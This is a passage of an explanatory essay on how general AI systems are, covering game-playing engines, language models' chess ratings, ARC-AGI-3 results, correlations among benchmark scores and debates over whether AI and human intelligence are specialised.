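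KataGo had probably met few such rings in its games against itself. A person who understands that a surrounded group dies can apply the idea to a group of any shape, whereas KataGo seems to have learned something that works only for the usual shapes. This doesn't show that all narrow systems have such gaps. KataGo's gap may come from the limited range of positions that self-play produces, rather than from its lack of other abilities.

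The example does show that whether a system counts as capable depends heavily on the stated standard. KataGo can beat any human who plays in the usual way, but it can't reliably avoid a blunder that an amateur would see. It also can't learn from the loss, as a person would by watching for rings in the next game, because its network stays the same until somebody retrains it.

### How well language models play chess

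Language models can do far more things than AlphaZero, but they play chess much worse. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against engines of known strength. The ratings below use the scale of the chess website Lichess.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 3,000 positions a move | 2838 |
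| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen, a language model trained for chess | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, searching 100 positions a move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, on a high reasoning setting, played about as well as Stockfish limited to searching 100 positions instead of its usual millions. Stockfish's full-strength rating in April 2026 was 3652, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), but that rating comes from a separate list for engines, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's. Ratings based on 32 games are also rough, and the October 2026 test did not include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

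How well a language model plays chess depends heavily on training with chess games. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a version of Meta's language model Llama reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess data. It played well without needing to reason in words, as did an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which reached about 1700 by predicting the next move directly. But chess games alone aren't always enough. When other researchers trained the older model GPT-2 on them, it lost every game against the weakest version of Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves.

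Queen combines a small general language model, which had little or no chess training, with a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the language model to answer questions about the board using the chess network's internal activity. They then had it explain positions and the positions that would follow. They combined these explanations and kept those whose moves Stockfish did not rate as worse. After seven rounds of training on these explanations, Queen's rating had risen from 1782 to 2697.

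Before those seven rounds, they also tested a version of the language model that was given a written list of the pieces instead of the chess network. That version's rating was only 514, the same as that of a model that lost all 32 of its games. Most of Queen's chess skill therefore seems to depend on a narrow system inside it.

Playing well and explaining well are also partly separable. Queen chose sound moves more often than GPT-5.6 Sol but was worse at describing the ideas behind them. On a scale from 1 to 5, Queen scored 2.76 for its use of chess concepts and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so the scores may favor explanations like its own.

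A general system can also build a narrow one that works without it. Language models can write chess programs, as Deep Blue's engineers did. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested chess engines written by AI coding agents. The best had a rating of about 2096, and the typical engine played like an intermediate club member.

### Training on games to improve other reasoning

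Chess lessons seem to do little for children's other abilities, but some language models appear to benefit more from games. In *SPIRAL* (2025), researchers trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker, and a simple negotiation game. The models improved on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, although their training included neither. They also scored higher on all eight tests than models trained to imitate 25,000 examples of expert play.

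The researchers found that the models used some of the same reasoning patterns in games and mathematics. These included calculating expected value, which means weighing each outcome by its probability, and working through a problem case by case.

A model can also win games by learning rules that are useless elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of "King beats Queen" in a card game. If training rewards only the final result, it reinforces such rules along with good reasoning. *Stratagem* therefore weights each game in training to favour reasoning that could transfer. The paper reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

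These models had learned from a great deal of text before they played any games, so the games may have helped them use existing abilities more reliably without teaching them new ones. AlphaZero had no such abilities when it started playing. As with children's chess lessons, the fairest comparison is between training on games and an equal amount of training on something else.

### Unfamiliar games

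A general player should cope with a game that nobody prepared it for. Chollet, who had argued that practice can produce skill without intelligence, helped design a test of this ability. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games.

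The paper states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed every level, so a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

The scoring rewards players that learn from few actions. For each level, it divides a human baseline number of actions by the AI's number and squares the result. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/20)², or 25 percent. Later levels count for more, so completing only the first level of a five-level game at the human baseline earns a fifteenth of the total, or 6.7 percent. The best frontier model scored 0.5 percent at the test's launch in March 2026, so models rarely completed even the first level at the human baseline.

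Scores rose quickly. The Decoder reported 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and then 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6 Astra on two setups. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the foundation's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Another Mowshowitz review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the score for Claude Fable 5.2.

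| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that these features make a large difference.

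Whether 70 or 100 percent is the better measure depends on what counts as the system. The designers had good reason to distrust setups that people build for particular games. One such setup raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another. The adapted setup is less suspect because it improves the model's memory and contains no advice about how to play.

On that setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. It worked out each game's rules as it played and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own. MuZero needed the equivalent of years of practice for each Atari game, while Astra learned the games in this setup without any change to its network. Astra is therefore a general player in a sense that AlphaZero and MuZero were not.

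It is less clear how well Astra would score on Chollet's measure of intelligence, which also counts earlier experience. Developers can train a model on large numbers of similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that something similar happened with earlier ARC puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code even though it wasn't in the prompt. The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, which makes such training less useful, but outsiders can't tell how much of the rise it explains. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

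The low early scores may have measured more than the ability to learn rules. For *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers rewrote five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the original test, completed every level of all five. The comparison is loose, because the text versions lost some of the spatial puzzles and the public games are easier than the private ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that models could perceive the grids well enough, since they solved some games from the same input when given a good strategy. Both findings make sense if the models could read the grids but reasoned poorly about space, which could have hidden a stronger ability to learn rules.

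Smaller systems have done well too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of a contest for offline programs scored 72.56 percent. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. The entry tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder built the setup for this contest, but it used an open-source general language model to play the games. The result therefore doesn't show that engineers can build the ability to learn unfamiliar games without broad training.

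## Why do AI models that are good at one test tend to be good at others?

Developers measure language models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with fixed scoring. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that Google released Gemini 3 with a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks in very different subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes such tables as commonplace. AlphaZero's networks could each play only one game, but a language model that scores high on one test usually scores high on others too. One ability may lie behind all the scores, in which case engineers may be unable to raise one without the rest. Another possibility is that developers are working on everything at once, which they could choose to stop doing.

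### How strongly the scores correlate

Several researchers have analysed benchmark scores the way psychologists analyse IQ tests, with models in place of people. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used scores from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores, mostly of recent models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, covers major releases from 2019 to 2025. The table's last column gives the share of the variation in scores that a single dimension captured.

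| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, four tests | 42 | 4 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, seven tests | 11 | 7 | 78% |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because the researchers used different statistical methods and the highest shares come from models that took only four or five tests. Epoch AI found a lower share, about half, using a more varied set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. Many models had not taken all of them, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models.

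Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models, but many were near-copies, since people often adjust an existing model slightly and upload the result. They removed these mostly by comparing names and sizes. Among the 591 models that remained, scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. They had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge. They found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge.

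The correlations were so high partly because the tests were precise and similar to one another. Luck has little effect on a test with hundreds of questions, and a model doesn't get tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability. Three of them, on ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. More varied tests might have produced a weaker general factor.

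But the pattern extends across subjects. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a benchmark typically predicts rankings in another category almost as well as in its own.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a program that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the ones it has, to save developers the cost of running every test. Their data, from May 2026, covered 84 models and 133 benchmarks, including tests of long documents, images and computer use. Given scores on only five benchmarks, which covered science, general knowledge, programming contests and visual puzzles, the program predicted the others with a typical error of 3.93 points. In the reported scores alone,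 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the first component, so nearly all of them tended to improve together. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, also found that a few factors captured most of the structure in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A general factor is useful because a single benchmark can compare models only for a limited time. Once the best models score close to 100 percent on a test, their scores no longer show which is better, and a model from 2021 has no score on a test written in 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale for comparing models from different years.

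*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27 percent on it, a model at 140 should score 50 percent, and a model at 150 should score 73 percent. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores. If an old model took tests 1 and 2 and a new model took tests 2 and 3, the index can compare them through test 2.

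The numbers are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI set the scale, which has no maximum, by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a value.

Epoch AI's index gives each model a single number, and Epoch AI reports that these numbers match the models' test scores very well. If models had many unrelated strengths, the match would be poor. But the index, like socioeconomic status, could be a good summary without measuring a single underlying cause. It also suits general models better than narrow ones. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field.

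### The component on which Claude stands out

The second principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation left over after the first. In Epoch AI's data, its largest positive weights are on tests in which a model does office work, operates a computer or plays the factory-building game *Factorio*. Its largest negative weights are on tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics.

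The post's author first read this as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps also bad at mathematics. A colleague looked at the same numbers and said, "it's Claude", which led to the name "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

The component is small, and in Epoch AI's data it was only borderline significant when compared with components from random numbers. Krakauer, who tested at most 22 models, could not confirm a second dimension. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found better evidence by hiding some known scores and trying to predict them. Their predictions were most accurate with two dimensions. Four of the five models with the highest values on the second dimension were again Claude models, and the fifth was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

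However, the second components in the two analyses describe slightly different abilities. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, as in Epoch AI's, competition mathematics is at the opposite end from Claude. But tests that require web search are also at the mathematics end, while coding and long documents are at Claude's end. So Claude models seem to have a distinctive profile, but "agentic tasks" is too broad a name for what they do well.

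Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using separate versions of the index for each subject. Most generations of Claude score higher on software engineering than their general index value predicts, and lower on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, because Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general value. These gaps are relative to other language models, so a Claude model can score below expectations in mathematics and still be much better at it than its predecessors.

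The profile matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding and agents, and Epoch AI thinks the company is probably producing it on purpose. If so, a developer can raise some scores relative to others, though the small second component suggests that none has done so by much.

### A deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, many independent abilities each take separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

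A simple example shows why test scores can't easily distinguish these worlds. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have budgets of 10, 20 and 30 to spend on coding or mathematics. Each unit spent on one skill raises its score by one point and leaves the other unchanged. The table gives the coding score first, then the mathematics score.

| Developer | All split evenly | C spends twice as much on coding | C spends five times as much on coding |
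|---|---|---|---|
| A (budget 10) | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| B (budget 20) | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| C (budget 30) | 15, 15 | 20, 10 | 25, 5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.76 | −0.28 |

When everyone splits the money evenly, the scores correlate perfectly and one component captures all the variation. The skills are completely independent, and the component measures the size of each budget. A psychologist who saw only these scores might conclude that coding and mathematics were one ability, because models with 5, 10 and 15 units of a single ability would produce exactly the same scores in a deep world.

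If C spends twice as much on coding as on mathematics, the correlation falls to 0.76, but the first component still accounts for 88 percent of the variation. So a general factor can remain dominant despite some specialisation, even when the skills have nothing in common. With a more extreme split, C has the best coding model and ties for the worst at mathematics, and the correlation turns slightly negative. The skills were equally separable in all three cases, and looked like one ability only when the developers spent their money in similar ways.

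Real abilities could also lie between these extremes. Spending on coding might improve a model's mathematics a little. The sampling and mutualism accounts of human abilities describe how partly separate abilities could produce a general factor.

The history of AI supports both readings. AlphaGo, which mastered only Go, looks like a product of the contingent world. Early large language models looked more like products of the deep world. Their developers trained them to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, and they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

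More recently, developers have invested heavily in specialised training data, including simulated workplaces where models practise tasks from particular industries. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent reading than Claudiness. Companies would have less reason to pay for practice in every field if practice in one improved the rest. But the evidence is indirect. Such practice might also help in other fields, and a company that wanted a good accounting model would still buy accounting data if that were the quickest way to get one.

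Models could keep improving at nearly everything in either world. In the contingent world, though, developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, so broad progress would last only as long as they had the money and data to work on every skill. They could also save money by leaving some skills out.

### Release dates and the years of the strongest factor

The range of models' release dates can also make scores rise together. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so almost any two tests will correlate if the models span several years. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark of task length whose results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. A benchmark that covers only models from the past year is more likely to disagree with others.

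Krakauer measured how much of the general factor comes from scores rising over time. For each of five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to scores over time, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation in the individual benchmarks. Removing the trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent, and every correlation stayed positive. Models that scored above the trend on one test usually did so on the others too, so time explains part of the general factor but not most of it.

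He also split the models by period and compared their scores on four tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers used the same method until early 2024, training ever larger models on more text, and then began to diverge. Some built models that reason at length before they answer, and others relied more on tools or on specialised training in code. This would fit the contingent reading, since scores on different tests became less correlated when developers began using different methods.

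The 64 percent figure is very weak evidence for that story. If four models had random scores on four unrelated tests, the first component would on average account for about 60 percent of the variation, because with so few models the scores can't vary in many independent directions. For three models, the chance figure is over 70 percent. Krakauer acknowledges that the last group is too small for a significance test. The fall from 92 to 80 percent is harder to dismiss, and adding a fifth test, of graduate-level science, gives a similar fall, from 92 to 77 percent. But those figures come from groups of only seven or eight models. By 2024 the best models were also approaching the maximum score on some of the older tests, and small differences near the top of a scale can be mostly noise.

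### Size, shared text and the choice of tests

Bigger models tend to do better on most tests. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) correlated with the general factor at 0.54, which accounts for about 29 percent of its variation. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that size has more influence than this correlation suggests, and that the general factor is mostly a proxy for size.

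Kearns, then a master's student at Oxford, compared statistical models of AI models' scores on a public leaderboard. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor. Kearns's alternative assumed that an AI model's size raises several distinct capabilities, which raise its test scores. With this alternative, the dominant factor disappeared, and the fit to the data was better than factor analysis after accounting for complexity. Its capability estimates also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on size and principal components.

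This doesn't settle whether AI models have one general ability or many separate ones. Size acts like the budget in the example. A developer with more computing power can train a bigger model, and that model might have more of the one ability or more of the many. Kearns shows that the data are compatible with several capabilities that share a cause, and that someone who ignores the cause could mistake it for an ability.

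Models also learn from similar material. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that today's models perform alike across benchmarks because they all began by learning to predict internet text. Shared text could create a correlation only if some models learned more from it than others. Suppose every developer's text contains roughly the same mixture of law, medicine and computer code. A model that learns more from it will know more about all three, even if learning law doesn't help it learn medicine.

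The choice of tests also matters. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, widely used, economically valuable and not yet too easy. Developers try hard to do well on these benchmarks. Skills that no developer works on are less likely to have a popular test, so the data may leave out the abilities most likely to lag behind. Developers can also publish only their best results, although Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

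The choice of models has a similar effect, because nearly all of them are general-purpose language models. Including narrow systems such as Stockfish would weaken the general factor, as adding the chess program did in the invented table of five people. The correlations therefore describe only the kind of system that companies have chosen to build and sell.

### Experiments that could separate the readings

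Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that they haven't seen in training. If one deep ability drives performance, models with high general scores should do well on it too. If developers have instead trained each skill separately, scores on this task should correlate only weakly with other scores, because no one will have trained models for it. But outsiders don't know what the models have seen, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

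Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models. One was Raven's matrices, visual puzzles with a missing piece. In another, a model searched boxes for hidden tokens and had to avoid boxes it had already ruled out. In the third, it sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. Models' overall results on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks, as the deep reading predicts. But results on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with those averages.

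So general scores predict performance on some tasks that developers probably didn't target, but not on all of them. Both correlations are uncertain because they are based on only ten models. The three tests are also famous, so the models' training data probably includes a lot about them. The weak result for pictures may reflect how well the models process images rather than how well they reason.

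Another way to test the readings is to give every model the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained 61 models on the same practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, which took 1,464 training runs. This would remove much of the advantage of any model whose developer had already prepared it for a test.

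The share of the variation explained by the first component rose from 69 to 85 percent, and from 73 to 93 percent among models from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen. The change was especially large for a test in which models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Practice raised the average agreement between that test's ranking of the models and the rankings from other tests from 0.23 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement.

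Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smaller components in ordinary scores mostly reflect how much each model had trained on particular kinds of task. This element is contingent, since developers can add such training for one task at a time. After the models had equal practice, their scores differed along close to a single dimension, and models whose original training used more computing power ranked higher on it. This looks more like the deep world, because those models did better after practice on almost every task.

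But the original training was broad, so it could have improved many separate skills at once. Zhang and colleagues also tested each trained version only on the benchmark it had practised for, so they didn't check whether practice on one test improved performance on another. All the models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice.

A decisive experiment would change one skill and measure the others. Researchers could take identical copies of one model and give each the same amount of extra training in a different subject, such as coding, mathematics or law. Another copy would get the same amount of training on ordinary text, to show how much extra training helps regardless of subject. Researchers would then test every copy in every subject, using questions that none of them had seen. Because the copies start out identical, release date,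 size and earlier training could not explain any differences between them.

Suppose the original model scores 15 in both coding and mathematics, and extra coding training raises its coding score to 25. In a fully contingent world, its mathematics score would stay at 15, or match that of the copy trained on ordinary text. In a fully deep world, its mathematics score would also rise to about 25. A mathematics score of 18 would mean that coding training partly carries over to mathematics, but that a developer could still build much of one skill without the other.

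The answer could differ between pairs of skills. Coding practice might help with mathematics but not with law, and it might help with mathematics more than mathematics practice helps with coding. The experiment would also need to vary the original training, for example by leaving out computer code. Giving a broadly trained model extra training can show how far a skill improves on its own, but not whether the model could have acquired that skill without the broad training.

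## How does AI's pattern of strengths differ from the human one?

The correlations among language models come from comparing models only with one another. They show that a model ahead of its rivals in chemistry is usually ahead in coding too, but they don't show whether any person has a similar pattern of strengths. These invented scores illustrate the difference.

| Test-taker | Chemistry exam | Shape puzzles |
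|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 30 |
| Person 1 | 10 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Person 3 | 30 | 90 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the models, and also among the people. Yet every model is better at chemistry than at puzzles, while every person is better at puzzles. When all six are grouped together, the correlation is −0.74. As with human test scores, a correlation can't reveal a strength or weakness that the whole group shares.

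### Models and people on the same scales

On real tests, most people do well on visual puzzles but no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each test-taker one number, which can't represent both patterns. In September 2026, researchers extended the index to four abilities and added nine tiers of human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts.

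The extended version gives each benchmark a weight for each ability. The index's S-shaped curve uses the weighted sum of a test-taker's abilities instead of a single ability, and it starts at the score expected from guessing, such as 25 percent on a four-option exam. Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

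| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and hard mathematics | Above all nine tiers |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average people, behind experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Tests from before mid-2024 | Unknown, because no current model took the main ones |

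On one chemistry test, people with PhDs in the subject scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent. But tests like this one measure wide recall more than the ability to do research. Every model since 2023 scores above the human tiers on the scientific scale, which would be hard to believe if the scale measured the ability to make discoveries.

Only 6 percent of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, about six per test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the analysis settled on two different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and nudged each new model in a family above the one before it. All ten runs then found the same four abilities, but four of the runs placed the human tiers differently, with the best models still below the average person at puzzles. Both placements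 fitted the scores equally well.

The human tiers are also composites. The "average human" combines online workers, volunteers and other groups who took different tests, so the analysis can't show whether any individual has a profile like a model's. Its assumption about experts also rules out someone who excels at chemistry but is very bad at puzzles. There is stronger evidence that one number is not enough, since four abilities predicted left-out scores far better than one did. The size of each gap is less certain and can change quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the gap on puzzles has narrowed.

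### Scoring AI on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of abilities that psychologists derived from a century of human test scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
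|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, but the table shows that progress can be uneven. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for mathematics rose from 4 to full marks, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. A system could have a total score of 90 and still forget each day's work, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile.

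The equal weights are a choice, and so is the list of abilities, which comes from research on people. The abilities also overlap; for example, advanced mathematics problems require reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge. A weakness in one ability could therefore lower the score for another.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure of how far a model's profile departs from the human one. "Jagged" is the usual word for a profile with high peaks and deep valleys. For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score *x* and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

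*z* = (*x* − μ)/σ

They limit *z* to a range such as −3 to +3, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these values over *N* tasks:

*J* = √(Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²/*N*)

The worked example uses human scores from a mathematics competition, which averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and from an early set of ARC puzzles, which averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8 percent.

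| Model | Mathematics | *z* | Puzzles | *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Gemini became less jagged because it improved more at its weaker task. A model that beat people by the same margin at everything would have a *J* of zero, so a model can have a smooth profile without being at a human level.

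The index depends heavily on which people and tasks it includes. The people in the mathematics competition were strong students, and both models would look more jagged if compared with ordinary adults. A chess engine tested only on chess would have a *J* of zero, since a single score can't vary. Morris and colleagues present the two-task example only as an illustration of the method.

### Ranking minds on one line

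In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single scale can rank minds like these. They reject the common view that AI progresses from narrow skill to human level and then to superintelligence.

Part of their case is that comparing minds depends on how much weight each ability gets. In the invented table, Model 3 and Person 3 both average 60, but the model is ahead if chemistry counts for slightly more, and the person is ahead if puzzles do. The scores can't settle which weighting is right. Real minds face a huge number of possible goals and surroundings, and there is no neutral way to list them all, let alone weigh them. Using people as the standard only hides the choice, because people have weaknesses of their own. They learn language easily but have small working memories and are slow at arithmetic.

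Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one underlying quantity produces success at everything. Without such a quantity, a single scale is harder to defend. Seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet it isn't obvious that this depends on the same quantity as solving verbal puzzles. IQ tests may predict wider abilities in people, but a language model with a high IQ score might lack the abilities that usually accompany such a score in a person.

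Some researchers call AI a "strange" intelligence because its successes and failures don't follow the human pattern. If they are right, an absurd mistake isn't enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as people do with optical illusions. KataGo's trouble with surrounded rings of stones may be a similar case.

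One can accept most of this and still believe that some minds are more general than others. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that intelligence only has to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". A person can clearly learn more kinds of task than a bee can, even if we have no exact scale for measuring this. The LessWrong article *general intelligence* notes that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb inside. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point with falcons and sperm whales. Each would die in the other's surroundings, but people have built machines that fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than sperm whales.

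Building those machines took many people and generations of stored knowledge, so they are evidence about human societies as well as individual minds. The reply still succeeds for extreme cases, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede when they describe chess machines as narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". The dispute is about closer cases, such as a person and a current language model, where each does well at many things the other does badly.

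AI's uneven profiles matter for separability because they show that a system can exceed the human level in some areas without first reaching it in all of them, contrary to what the single-line picture suggests. *General intelligence* adds that breadth and human-level performance may not go together in minds very different from ours, so a system could also be very broad but mediocre.

### Is the human mind specialised too?

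In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further and deny that human intelligence is general at all. Evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival. Walking across a crowded room feels easy to people but is hard for machines, while chess is hard for people and easy for machines. The researchers ask whether Magnus Carlsen is "actually any good at chess", since ordinary computers play far better. On this view, he is good by human standards, but those standards are low because people are bad at chess.

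Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They accept that no mind can do well in every possible world, but argue that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and within their real limits can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims can be true, but what a mind can do within real limits matters more for engineering, which is also why a complete table of medical answers was no use as a design.

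They recommend judging AI by how quickly it learns useful new tasks, and they expect specialists to do better than generalists. For example, they think protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AIs. One of their reasons is the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is weak evidence that capabilities can be built separately, because real tasks aren't a random sample of possible problems. If two tasks have a lot in common, an AI may do better by learning both.

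Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, finds that even human expertise can be narrow. In one study, surgeons' years of practice did not predict how well they did on a surgical simulator. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, expert players found it harder to adapt than novices did.

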